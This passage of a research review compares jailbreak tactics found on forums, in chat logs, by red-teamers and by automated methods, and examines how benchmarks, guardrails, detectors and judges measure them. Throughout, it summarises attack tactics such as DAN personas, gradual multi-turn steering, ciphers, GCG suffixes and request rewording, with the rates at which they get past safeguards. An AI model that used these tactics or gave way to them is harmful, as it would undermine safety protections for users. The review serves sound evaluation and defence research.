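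| Strings found by a search program | Not found: Shen and colleagues | Not found: *WildTeaming at Scale* | Rare: Giarrusso and colleagues | Common: Zou and colleagues |

No family in the table belongs to only one source. The first five appear in all four sources, although in different proportions. Ciphers and machine-found strings distinguish researchers' attacks from ordinary users' prompts, at least in data from 2023. The data on ordinary users can't show whether gradual steering does too, because the Shen collection contains single prompts and WildTeaming kept only single-turn conversations.

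"Not found" also doesn't mean that a tactic is absent from a source. For shared prompts, it means that none of the 11 large groups was built around the tactic. For logs, it means that the tactic wasn't among the 35 that researchers identified by reading about 200 prompts. A tactic that one user in a thousand tries could easily be missing from both lists.

### Tactics that look unique to one source

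Narrower tactics are more likely than whole families to appear in only one source, but they can also spread. DAN personas that lose points for refusing, for example, seem to have originated on forums. But hundreds of people pasted DAN prompts into WildChat, and automated methods have used DAN-style prompts as starting material. Giarrusso and colleagues also found them in 22 of their students' dialogues. Of the 331 role-plays that the students combined with other tactics, 240 cast the model as a different AI, much as DAN does.

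Erotic character play is a stronger candidate for a tactic that appears in only one source. It is prominent on FlowGPT and dominates the flagged messages in WildChat. *WildTeaming at Scale* lists 35 tactics found by reading logs by hand, including "roleplay as a sexual character", and assigning a sexual character is also one of the dominant tactics that users combine with rarer ones. None of the nine tasks that Giarrusso and colleagues set their students asked for sexual content, so the students had little reason to try it.

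This difference comes mostly from what people want. Red-teamers paid to obtain erotica would probably write similar prompts within the hour. WildTeaming also added the tactics it mined from logs to the pool for its automated attacks, so even this tactic is no longer confined to users.

Gibberish suffixes are the clearest case of a tactic with a single origin, because a person can't calculate them by hand. But anyone can paste one, and the students did so in 51 dialogues. Piet and colleagues left such attacks out of their study of jailbreak detectors, saying they are less common, are expensive to produce and require expertise. The expense and expertise are needed to find a suffix, but not to copy one that works on many requests.

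Piet and colleagues provide evidence that GCG suffixes differ from what forum users write. They compared a detector that retrained itself each week on new prompts with one that attached other harmful questions to a suspected jailbreak and checked whether a model answered them. The first did better on shared prompts, but the second was better at catching unfamiliar attacks such as GCG suffixes. A detector trained on human-written jailbreaks can therefore miss attacks that don't resemble them.

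Elaborate ciphers appear in two of the sources. They make up most of the expert attacks that Zhu and colleagues selected, and an automated system also used them against well-protected models. One user in the 2023 prompt logs tried a related but simpler tactic, assigning forbidden phrases to made-up variable names and then asking the model to combine them, which takes no decoding skill from the user or the model.

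Gradual steering is common among recruited red-teamers. When the students used it alone, it succeeded in 12 of 36 dialogues (33%), compared with 13.6% of dialogues overall. Anthropic's misuse reports describe some malicious users doing something similar by spreading a harmful task over several sessions. Nobody has counted how often ordinary users do it.

The way researchers use public logs could hide which tactics appear in only one source. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes 98,626 conversations for training detectors, in which WildChat supplies only safe examples. Piet and colleagues also use WildChat for harmless requests and describe it as containing nothing else, although Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of just seven known jailbreaks there. If a WildChat user steered a model gradually and the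 researchers didn't notice, a detector trained on these data would learn to treat the attempt as safe.

Persuasion is the least convincing example of a tactic found only in research, because people use many of PAP's techniques without working from a list. Logged prompts include polite requests, claims that the harmful act serves a good cause, and invented professional duties. Automated attacks differ mainly because a program can try every technique on a list instead of only those that come to mind.

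### Whether programs find the tactics that people find

Panfilov and colleagues claim that some tactics that people discovered "do not emerge naturally from automated pipelines". Their examples are multi-turn attacks, past-tense framing (asking how people did something in the past) and payload splitting, which breaks a request into pieces for the model to reassemble. They also say these tactics transfer well between models once found. They make the claim in their review of earlier work, with citations, and don't test it in their own experiments.

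Those experiments measured how often attacks succeeded. All four methods gave the attacking model instructions with examples that people had chosen, so the results can't show what a program would invent without them. Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers' success correlated more strongly with their knowledge of social sciences than of science and engineering. This is consistent with persuasion being important to these attacks, though one of the four methods, PAP, was designed around persuasion.

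For multi-turn attacks, the claim is partly true because of how PAIR was designed. PAIR writes only single-turn attacks, so it could never show that five innocent questions work better than one suspicious one. Crescendo can carry out such an attack because its designers already knew the idea. Past-tense framing would be a fairer test, since PAIR can rewrite a request in the past tense. Researchers would have to remove the human examples and count how often past-tense framing appeared in the output.

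Newer systems can add their own tactics. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), an automated attacker for long conversations, two of the eight most frequent tactics weren't on the starting list. Their names, "progressive context anchoring" and "incremental context framing", suggest that both are forms of gradual steering. The other six share names with categories that Scale AI's red-teamers used. One of these, "hidden intention streamline", already covers a series of harmless-looking questions, so the system probably found useful variations on a human tactic rather than a new family of tactics.

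Conversely, Panfilov and colleagues also say that human red-teamers often miss unnatural but highly effective inputs that white-box methods find. This is easier to accept, since someone typing into a chat window can't use the model's gradients to search for such inputs.

### Whether new attacks are mostly old ones recombined

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026) argues that new attacks mostly recombine old ones. If so, training a model against enough of the components would also protect it against many attacks that nobody has written yet.

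Whether the claim holds depends heavily on how broadly a component is defined. If "role-play" is a component, almost no new persona counts as a new tactic, but if each WildTeaming cluster is a component, new ones kept appearing in LMSYS-Chat-1M even after thousands of WildChat prompts. A fair test has to set the list of components before looking at new attacks, because someone who can add to the list afterward can describe nearly any attack as a combination.

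Piet and colleagues ran a similar test with a detector instead of a list. They trained it on jailbreaks from the first month of their data and didn't update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Most later jailbreaks therefore still resembled the early ones closely enough for the detector to recognize them.

This result supports the recombination claim for shared prompts, but it probably overstates how little they changed. Part of the data came from JailbreakChat, a small site. Piet and colleagues sampled its prompts for each day in proportion to their votes, so popular old prompts could keep reappearing in later months. The study also covers only reusable prompts written by people in 2023.

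Research attacks can be new in ways that barely affect the finished prompt. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) gives each published attack two labels, one for how it searches for prompts and one for how it disguises the request. PAIR and TAP differ mainly in how they search, and both can produce a role-play prompt that a forum user might have written. The number of new attack papers may therefore be much higher than the number of new tactics.

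The evidence for recombination is strongest among attacks written in readable text. GCG suffixes are a clear exception, because combining personas, excuses and fictional settings can't produce them. Ciphers are harder to classify. Encoding requests was already an old idea when experts began hiding them in chess openings, but a detector trained only on simpler ciphers might still miss the new one.

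### Tactics in live traffic in 2026

More recent evidence comes from Sangfor, a company that sells a small model, called a guardrail, to screen messages to and from its clients' chatbots. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for threats the guardrail has missed and retrains it to catch them. Between April and June 2026, the company had to add 15 new kinds of threat.

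The study presents six of these in detail. Three are harmful subjects the guardrail hadn't covered, such as help with gambling. The other three are jailbreak tactics: rewriting a request in classical Chinese, framing it as role-play, and disguising it in mathematical symbols. The system failed to learn to detect another of the 15, an attack in a language with little available training data.

Ming and colleagues paired each of the three jailbreak tactics with a published attack of the same kind. The role-play attack dates from 2023, the symbolic one from 2025 and the classical Chinese one from 2026. They trained the guardrail on synthetic examples modeled on the threats they had confirmed, then tested it on prompts made with the published attacks. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and reflect both the share of attacks a detector catches and the share of its alarms that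 are correct.

| Tactic | Score on the published attack just before the relevant update | Score just after |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 74.8 | 94.0 |
| Role-play framing | 88.6 | 98.0 |
| Mathematical symbols | 77.3 | 92.4 |

The result for mathematical symbols is the most informative because the score on the published attack had stayed between about 71 and 78 through five earlier updates for other threats. The jump to 92.4 therefore probably came from examples of this tactic. For role-play, the later gain is harder to interpret because unrelated updates had already raised the score from 82 to as high as 92 before it fell back.

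These gains suggest that the live attacks resemble the published ones, but they don't show who copied whom. Users may have read about the tactics or invented them independently, and role-play was popular on forums before the 2023 paper appeared. Sangfor's security team collects techniques from research papers, security forums and its own exercises, so it is more likely to recognize a tactic in the traffic if researchers have already described it. Some messages could have come from clients testing their own chatbots.

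Even so, the study weakens the division between ordinary users and researchers that the 2023 data suggest. None of the large groups of shared prompts in those data relied on encoding or obfuscation, but by 2026 two such tactics got past a commercial guardrail often enough that the company retrained it. Gradual steering remains unmeasured. Ming and colleagues report that their clients' traffic is overwhelmingly single-turn, which suggests the tactic is uncommon there. However, their system examines only single requests and single exchanges, so it would have missed an attack spread over a longer conversation.

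## How benchmarks choose their attack prompts

Sangfor could look at its clients' traffic to see which attacks were getting through. Most people who build safety benchmarks can't see such traffic, so they take attacks from research papers, code repositories and prompt-sharing sites. They also have reasons not to copy the mix of attacks that users send, since other teams must be able to rerun the attacks and designers usually want several kinds, including rare ones.

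### Benchmarks first released before 2025

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 17 attacks on eight models in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, a benchmark later renamed JailbreakRadar. Only three of the attacks are shared prompts, the ones with the most votes on JailbreakChat. The other 14 come from published research.

| How the attack is made | Attacks |
|---|---|
| A user wrote and shared it | AIM, Devmoderanti, Devmode v2 |
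| Encoding, translating or splitting the request | Base64, Combination, Zulu, DrAttack |
| A search that starts from a human-written jailbreak | AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, LAA |
| Revision guided by gradients or scores | GCG, COLD, PAIR, TAP |
| A language model trained to write attacks | MasterKey, AdvPrompter |
| Different generation settings, with the request unchanged | Generation Exploitation |

People wrote more of the material than the split of three to 14 suggests. AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and LAA all start from human-written jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues couldn't get the code for MasterKey, so they used the best template in its paper to rewrite AIM. The benchmark therefore includes AIM twice, as posted and as rewritten. At least seven of the 17 attacks use or build on a complete jailbreak that a person wrote.

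LAA had the highest average success rate, 85% across the eight models. It adds a suffix found by random search to a human-written template, so its success can't be attributed entirely to either people or programs. However, the attacks that started from such templates produced similar prompts, and even small detection models blocked them completely.

These results are now historical, and they mix two ways of counting success. Most attacks got one response per prompt, but Generation Exploitation got 50 per question and counted as successful if any of them worked.

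JailbreakBench has a similar mix. Its attack prompts come from five strategies, according to *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026). Four (GCG, PAIR, DSN and random search) query or optimize against a target model. The fifth, JBC, uses templates, probably from JailbreakChat. JailbreakBench requires researchers to release the attack prompts they submit, so its contents depend on what researchers choose to work on.

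HarmBench is a framework for comparing automated attacks, and GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR were among the strongest in its tests. StrongREJECT is best known for its scoring method, which checks whether an answer is specific and convincing as well as whether the model refused.

Researchers often use a benchmark's requests without its attacks. Scale AI's red-teamers and the WildTeaming team, for example, both used HarmBench requests but made their own attacks. Two published results "on HarmBench" may therefore share no attack prompts.

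Few studies from this period directly compare shared templates with published methods. When Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with JailbreakChat templates, PAIR usually did better, but it had many more tries.

### The MLCommons attack set

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, published in October 2026, has a more explicit selection procedure. Maple and colleagues took its attacks from academic papers, practitioner reports and community submissions, and invented none. They implemented 12 attacks but analyzed only 11 because of a problem with the automated judge.

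The attack categories come from *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has at least one attack from each of the eight categories, but doesn't cover all 17 mechanisms. The last column below gives the share of responses to attacked requests that the judge marked as unsafe, averaged over the systems tested.

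| Family | Category | Example | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Plain edits | Misspelling or rewording the request | 12.0–14.9% |
| Perturbation | Transferable edits | Adding a reusable suffix that a program found | 12.0–14.9% |
| Encoding abuse | Encoding and Unicode tricks | Writing the request in Base64 | 12.0–14.9% |
| Encoding abuse | Wrappers and schemas | Putting the request inside a data file | 32.8% |
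| Overt carriers | Direct override | Telling the model to ignore its instructions | 12.0–14.9% |
| Overt carriers | Role-play and templates | Giving the model a persona | 35.7% |
| Composition and ordering | Content framing and deception | Surrounding the request with harmless context | Not analyzed |
| Composition and ordering | Fragment assembly | Splitting the request for the model to rejoin | Below 32.8% |

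Role-play, the most typical tactic in shared prompts, was also the most effective category here. Because the categories describe how an attack works, a role-play attack from a research paper would fall in the same category as one from a forum. The result doesn't show that forum users write better attacks than researchers.

To build the taxonomy, the team searched academic databases, code repositories and online lists of attacks for material from 2015 to 2025. They included the lists because important jailbreaks often circulate among practitioners before they appear in a paper. But they required enough detail to classify each attack, and gave priority to sources with a clear threat model, reproducible materials or measured success rates. Forum posts rarely have these, so the material they collected probably favors attacks from research.

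The taxonomy also gives each mechanism a "prevalence" value, which measures how much of the collected evidence concerns that mechanism, not how often deployed chatbots face it. The team counted reusable types of attack rather than uses, so the hundreds of people who sent the DAN prompt in WildChat might together add one item to the evidence, while five papers about slightly different suffix searches might add five.

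One of the taxonomy's rules excludes multi-turn attacks because they depend on the state of the conversation and are harder to label and repeat. Yet most of the Scale AI red-teamers' successful attacks were multi-turn. Version 1.0 of the benchmark also excludes multi-turn attacks.

The taxonomy also leaves out prompts that combine several tactics without a clearly dominant one. Shared and logged prompts typically combine several, so annotators who apply the rule strictly could exclude many of the prompts people write. If they apply it loosely, they have to choose one label for a prompt that uses several tactics.

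Maple, Tapwal and colleagues aim for balanced coverage of jailbreak styles. They worry that well-known styles dominate existing tests, so a developer could block those styles and still have a chatbot that is vulnerable to others. This is a good reason to include rare attacks, but balanced coverage also means that an average over the benchmark's attacks doesn't estimate how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use.

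The attacks were probably stronger than many that a user would copy from a website, because Maple and colleagues tried a range of documented settings for each attack on three development models and kept the settings with the highest success rates. They later tested one of those models, Qwen 2.5 7B, in the benchmark itself, and they warn that its result may therefore look worse than it should.

### How the seed requests were selected

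The benchmark has 264 seed requests, 24 for each of 11 categories of harm. They come from a public set of about 12,000 prompts that MLCommons made for its general safety benchmark, AILuminate.

Maple and colleagues sent these prompts to 12 systems, kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two, and ranked them by how many systems responded safely. Two people then chose 24 prompts from the top 75 in each category, preferring short, direct ones that would be easy to transform.

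Some benchmarks select requests that most systems refuse but some answer, so an attack can make a difference. However, a model's failure rate on these requests is a poor estimate of its failure rate on harmful requests in general. Short, direct requests also differ from the long story prompts common in chat logs.

### The resilience gap

Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems, which are models that anyone can download. They chose them mainly by the number of recent downloads, with at most one model per company in each of two size classes. Each system received the plain requests and the attacked versions. The resilience gap is

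safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack.

A positive gap means that the attacks made unsafe responses more common. Overall, the unsafe-response rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

The gap varied widely between systems. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller ones. If the overall average weights every system equally, the gap for the five larger ones must have averaged about −0.5 points, so the attacks had almost no net effect on them. Three of those five (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than on plain requests.

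A negative gap can mean that a model detects a jailbreak and refuses it whatever the request, as GPT-3.5 did after its November 2023 update. It can also mean that the model couldn't interpret the transformed request, or that the judge couldn't interpret the reply. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell these explanations apart. The low rates for encoding are particularly ambiguous, because some models may have failed to decode the requests.

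The effect also varied by type of harm:

| Type of harm | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Attacks had the largest effect on the types of harm where models rarely failed without them. However, the rates for plain requests are based on few cases. Each type of harm has 192 plain responses (24 requests to each of eight systems), so a rate of 1.56% is three responses.

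Sexual content was the only category with a negative gap, although it dominates the flagged messages in WildChat. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence that its attacks help with what most jailbreakers in that log wanted. This may be because it lacks the erotic personas that WildChat users pasted. Outsiders can't check, because Maple and colleagues don't publish the names of the attacks.

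The judge's errors add more uncertainty. On 859 human-labeled responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge with them would flag about 37.9% of responses even if all of them were safe, and this one flagged only 18.65% under attack. The labeled responses were probably harder to judge than most of those in the benchmark.

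Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise. The gap between role-play and encoding attacks is more trustworthy because it is so large, but the judge may make more mistakes on some kinds of attack than on others.

### Synthetic prompts described as real ones

A dataset's name can be misleading about where its prompts came from. Chang and colleagues tested their jailbreak detector on WildJailbreak, which they describe as "naturally occurring jailbreak prompts collected from real-world interactions". But *WildTeaming at Scale*, which introduced the dataset, describes it as synthetic.

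For the training set, GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests. The team used its usual method to turn these into 82,728 attacks, with Mixtral or GPT-4 writing each attack from two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Only the tactics came from users, in the form of GPT-4's descriptions.

The dataset also contains 50,050 plain harmless requests and 78,706 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, to teach models not to refuse too much. A separate test set has about 2,000 harmful attacks and 250 harmless prompts that look like attacks. A prompt that looks like an attack is therefore not necessarily a real jailbreak in origin or purpose.

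Random selection removes information about which tactics people use together. In logs, some tactics appear together because they suit the same story or aim. A program that draws tactics at random may combine a fake system announcement with a joke and a claim of consent, even if no one would write such a prompt.

Chang and colleagues report that their system detected 87.5% of the WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 54.0% for Llama Guard 4. Language models built these attacks from users' tactics, so the result doesn't show how well the system would detect prompts that users wrote themselves.

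Experiments in WildTeaming suggest that the two kinds of prompt aren't interchangeable. The researchers trained versions of a Llama 2 model on different safety data, then attacked each version with human-written templates from the Shen collection and with the WildJailbreak test set.

| Safety data added to training | Success of human-written templates | Success of WildJailbreak attacks |
|---|---|---|
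| None | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Existing public data, including shared prompts | 27.3% | 67.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 14.0% | 1.7% |

Training on existing public data made the model much safer against human-written templates but barely helped against WildJailbreak's attacks. Training on WildJailbreak's data helped against both, and it helped more against the templates than the public data did. The model trained on WildJailbreak's data still failed 14.0% of the time against the templates, but testing it only on WildJailbreak's attacks would have shown a failure rate of 1.7%. The model is old, and the training sets differed in more than the origin of their attacks, so the exact figures matter less than the contrast.

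Real user prompts can carry wrong labels too. Chang and colleagues' detector flags prompts that resemble stored jailbreaks. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, including a request for a day's itinerary in Rome. That request matched a travel-planning template from the Shen collection's file of jailbreaks. The template is harmless, judging by the parts that Chang and colleagues print. They attribute such errors to cautious matching, but a wrong label in the collection is a simpler explanation for this one.

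The same test shows how an evaluation can include prompts that the detector has already stored. The detector's store includes the Shen collection, which contains prompts from JailbreakChat. The test includes AIM, one of JailbreakChat's most popular prompts, and the detector caught it every time. It may have done so only because AIM was already in its store.

The phrase "in the wild" in a paper's title can also confuse readers about which attacks a test contains, because papers use it for different things. Shen and colleagues used it for prompts that people shared online, the WildTeaming team used it for tactics in chat logs, and the benchmark GuidedBench uses it for attack methods from published studies.

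### Borrowed tactics in new wording

The research organization FAR.AI describes its sources more carefully. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques from papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers, and developed a few themselves. The set has 23 ways of carrying a request, 21 additions such as personas, 17 transformations such as encodings, and six follow-up messages. Combinations of these techniques can form more than 100 million attacks.

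Timm and colleagues mostly adapted the public prompts they found instead of copying them. They expected exact copies to work less well because developers block widely shared prompts. Blocked copies of 2023 prompts often worked again after small changes, which supports this choice.

If a researcher adapts a trick from a Discord server by writing a general version of it, the tactic comes from a user and the wording from the researcher. Labeling the prompt either "community" or "research" would leave out one of these origins.

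Timm and colleagues also exclude methods that repeatedly query a target and revise the attack, such as GCG, because running them on thousands of combinations would take too many resources. The test therefore represents users who paste prepared prompts better than users who adapt to each refusal. Its follow-up messages are fixed, whereas a person would adjust theirs to the model's replies.

### What a benchmark should record

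A single field for "source" can't describe prompts with this much history. The problems in these benchmarks suggest a longer record for each prompt:

| What to record | What it would make visible |
|---|---|
| Who or what wrote the seed request | That GPT-4 wrote WildJailbreak's requests |
| Where and when each tactic was found | Whether a role-play attack came from a forum or a paper |
| Who or what wrote the final wording | That Mixtral or GPT-4 wrote an attack built on users' tactics |
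| Any earlier prompt it derives from | That AIM appears twice in JailbreakRadar |
| Why the designers chose it | Whether they went by votes, by success rate or by coverage |
| Which models they used to tune it | That Qwen 2.5 7B helped select attacks later used against it |
| How many people used it, and in which log | Whether "prevalence" refers to papers or to users |
| The whole conversation, if there was one | Whether the benchmark has dropped the earlier turns |

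Benchmark designers will often have to enter "unknown" for how many people used a prompt, since companies don't publish their logs. That is still better than entering a number that readers may mistake for a measure of use.

Maple and colleagues already keep internal records of each attack's source, category and settings, which authorized reviewers can inspect. They withhold the prompts because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train models on the test. These are good reasons, but they apply much less to totals. MLCommons could publish how many of its 12 attacks came from papers, from practitioner reports and from community submissions without revealing any prompts.

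## Whether the choice of attacks changes measured safety

Several experiments have tested whether the choice of attacks changes measured safety by keeping a model or a detector fixed and changing the prompts. The results usually changed, but the attacks weren't always the reason, because the share of harmless prompts, the wording of the requests and the judge can also affect a score.

### Guardrails on public and new prompts

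Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guardrails on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public datasets and included plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, jailbreaks from the Shen collection and another public set, and 500 harmless messages. Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, classifying 91.0% of them correctly, but it classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly.

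Part of the drop for some guardrails comes from the mix of harmless and harmful prompts rather than from the attacks. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls when they become rarer. The table therefore adds estimates for harmful prompts alone, which assume that each guardrail handled harmless prompts equally well in both sets. The new set has only ten harmless prompts, so this assumption can't shift the estimates for new prompts by more than about seven points.

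| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new | Errors on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% | 9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% | 8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% | 12% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% | 36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% | 34% |
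| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% | 3% |

Qwen3Guard's drop remains after the correction, while LlamaGuard-3-8B's shrinks from 26 points to about three. The ranking also changes, as Qwen3Guard caught more harmful public prompts than any of the other five but the second fewest new ones.

Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or LlamaGuard-3-1B may be a better choice where new attacks are likely, because their accuracy fell least. But both got more than a third of the harmless prompts wrong. A guardrail with that error rate that catches half of the new attacks does little to distinguish attacks from harmless prompts.

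The new prompts differ from the public ones in subject and style as well as age. Many present a request as security testing for a company or as academic research. Others resemble customer service requests, such as one from a bereaved shopper who wants a refund after the deadline. Another is a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. There is no obvious reason for a guardrail built to catch requests about weapons or hate to block the shopper's request, and blocking the question about chemicals could do harm. A guardrail's developer could reasonably reject these labels even though Young's two annotators agreed on them.

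Young thinks the guardrails' training data may have contained the public prompts, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. A better test would use new prompts that match the public ones in subject and style. Researchers wrote the study's new prompts, expecting certain styles to succeed, so the drop doesn't show how the guardrails would do against users.

The public set also varied in difficulty. On average, the ten guardrails let through 46% of the jailbreaks from the Shen collection, compared with 8% to 24% of JailbreakBench's plain requests, depending on the category. Letting some of those jailbreaks through may have been correct. When Piet and colleagues relabeled 2,674 of the collection's jailbreak entries, they kept only about 900 as general-purpose jailbreaks. Over a thousand of the rest were single-purpose role-plays from FlowGPT.

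Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 datasets to test how well detectors work on prompts from an unfamiliar source. The detectors use a model's internal activity to classify prompts as malicious or harmless. In the usual test, each dataset contributes prompts to both the training and the test data. Fomin instead left one whole dataset out of training and tested on it. The usual test gave an AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher, where AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt.

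A likely reason is that detectors learn to recognize datasets. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. If all the attacks in a test come from forums and all the harmless prompts come from chat logs, a detector can score well by distinguishing forum posts from chat messages.

### Simulating users from votes

Piet and colleagues wanted to test detectors on the jailbreaks people were using at each point in 2023. They had no company logs, so they used votes on JailbreakChat to simulate users. The Internet Archive had 188 usable snapshots of the site, from which they took 76 prompts and estimated each prompt's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) for every day.

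The simulation has two types of user. Novices pick well-known prompts, so their chance of choosing a prompt is proportional to its net votes, v. Experienced users follow trends, so their chance is proportional to dv/dt, the rate at which the prompt is gaining votes. Negative values count as zero. For each day, the team drew ten jailbreaks, each with an equal chance of coming from a novice or an experienced user.

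Suppose the site has only two prompts. The old one has 800 net votes and gains two a day, and the new one has 200 and gains 18 a day. A novice picks the old prompt 80% of the time, and an experienced user picks it 10% of the time. If each type of user makes half the picks, the old prompt makes up 45% of the simulated jailbreaks.

This produced about 3,000 jailbreaks. The team added the 900 from the Shen collection, inserted a different harmful question into each prompt that lacked one, and mixed in 19,650 harmless messages from WildChat. The error rates below are for detectors set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless messages.

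| Detector | Jailbreaks missed, whole period | Jailbreaks missed, last month |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Retrained every week on its own verdicts | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Retraining the detector on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on human labels, because the prompts changed slowly enough for each week's detector to label the next week's prompts correctly. When it started with only one week of labeled data, the self-trained detector could no longer reach the 0.1% false-alarm rate.

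The same kind of detector, which missed about one community jailbreak in 300, did far worse on automated attacks. The team made 1,200 prompts with GCG suffixes and 1,600 with AutoDAN, none of which were in the training data. Of the prompts that got a harmful answer from the target model, the retrained detector caught 14% of those made with GCG and 10% of those made with AutoDAN. This is the clearest case of the choice of attacks changing the result, because the detector's task stayed the same.

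The simulation only roughly approximates real traffic, because it relies on one website's voters and assumes an even split between novices and experienced users. It also can't represent people who send the same prompt repeatedly, as Narotica users in WildChat did, 18 times on average.

### Changing the requests instead of the tactics

The seed requests in a benchmark can be unrealistic too. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used sets. They found that the requests rely heavily on "triggering cues", words and phrases that make bad intent obvious, such as "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers rarely incriminate themselves like this, so a model can pass the test by reacting to the cues.

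Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were also near-duplicates of one another at a similarity threshold of 0.95. Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of similar ones, which left 207 from AdvBench and all 200 from HarmBench.

They then had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request, guided by eight examples. The rewriting replaces sinister words with neutral ones or with descriptions, and moves real people and institutions into an invented setting, such as a video game. The aim is to keep all the details and the harmful purpose without stating that purpose.

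GPT-5.1 also judged the replies. A reply to a reworded request counted as a success only if it was unsafe in light of the original purpose and practical enough to use in the real world with minor changes. Replies to the original requests only had to be unsafe. These are some of the results for HarmBench:

| Model | Success rate, original requests | Success rate, reworded once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.5% | 89.0% |
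| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 83.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.0% | 78.5% |
| Grok 4 | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| Average of all ten models | 10.6% | 79.1% |

On AdvBench, the average rose from 3.9% to 87.5%. It rose by about as much on StrongREJECT, which was not used to design the method. The models' safety ranking also changed. GPT-4o tied for the safest of the ten on the original HarmBench requests but was the least safe on the reworded ones, while Grok 4 moved from last place to the middle.

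Golchin and Wetter conclude that models refuse mainly because of the cues, but their experiment doesn't establish this. It also moves requests into a game world, which is itself a jailbreak tactic and the most common one in shared prompts, so the rise could be largely an effect of the fiction. They don't report what happens when only the wording or only the setting changes.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) separate request from tactic differently. The harmful questions in their benchmark, *GuidedBench*, are direct and have no surrounding scenario, because they count the scenario as part of the attack. Under that rule, Golchin and Wetter's experiment compares plain requests with jailbroken ones, so one would expect a large difference.

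Anthropic's misuse reports still give some support to the criticism of the requests. They describe operators who put their aims in neutral terms or presented malware as routine programming. But Golchin and Wetter base their description of real attackers on earlier security research and don't compare the datasets with chat logs, where many people ask for forbidden things bluntly. A test would need both blunt and disguised requests to represent these users as well as the operators.

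### Differences that the judge creates

A judge's mistakes matter more when they depend on the attack, because they can then make one source of attacks look stronger than another. If the judge made the same mistakes on every attack, it would distort all the success rates in a similar way.

Huang and colleagues give examples. They tested ten published attacks on five models, with 180 questions that the models normally refuse. For each question, they listed the specific items and steps that a useful answer would contain, 4.3 on average, and had a language model check which of them appeared in the reply. They compared the results with those of older judges:

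- Older judges overrated MultiJail, which translates requests into less common languages, because the replies often answered a different question.
- They underrated PAIR, because its replies often came with safety disclaimers or an educational tone that made harmful content look harmless.
- They underrated DeepInception, which nests a request inside layers of fiction, because its replies contained so much irrelevant story.

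A comparison of translation attacks with role-play attacks could therefore favor translation even if role-play drew out more harmful information.

Judges also differ in which failed attacks they misclassify as successful. Huang and colleagues collected replies with recognizable faults and measured how often each judge rated them successful. A few of the replies did contain some harmful information, so that rating was not always a mistake.

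| Fault in the reply | Refusal keywords | HarmBench judge | StrongREJECT judge | GuidedBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled text | 74% | 36% | 11% | 4% |
| Restates the request without answering it | 88% | 64% | 17% | 5% |
| Misunderstands the question | 73% | 22% | 39% | 7% |
| Gives only general advice | 36% | 13% | 25% | 9% |

An attack that tends to produce garbled replies would look more successful with HarmBench's judge than with StrongREJECT's, and the opposite would be true of an attack that leads to misunderstandings. Keyword matching, which checks replies for typical refusal phrases, did worst. It almost reversed the GuidedBench ranking of attacks that don't need access to the model's internals.

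AutoDAN scored highest of the ten attacks in GuidedBench, at about 30%, although success rates above 90% have been reported elsewhere for some of the ten. These figures aren't directly comparable because GuidedBench gives partial credit. A reply with two of four listed points counts as half a success, while a yes-or-no judge might count it as a full one. AutoDAN was also run on only two of the five models.

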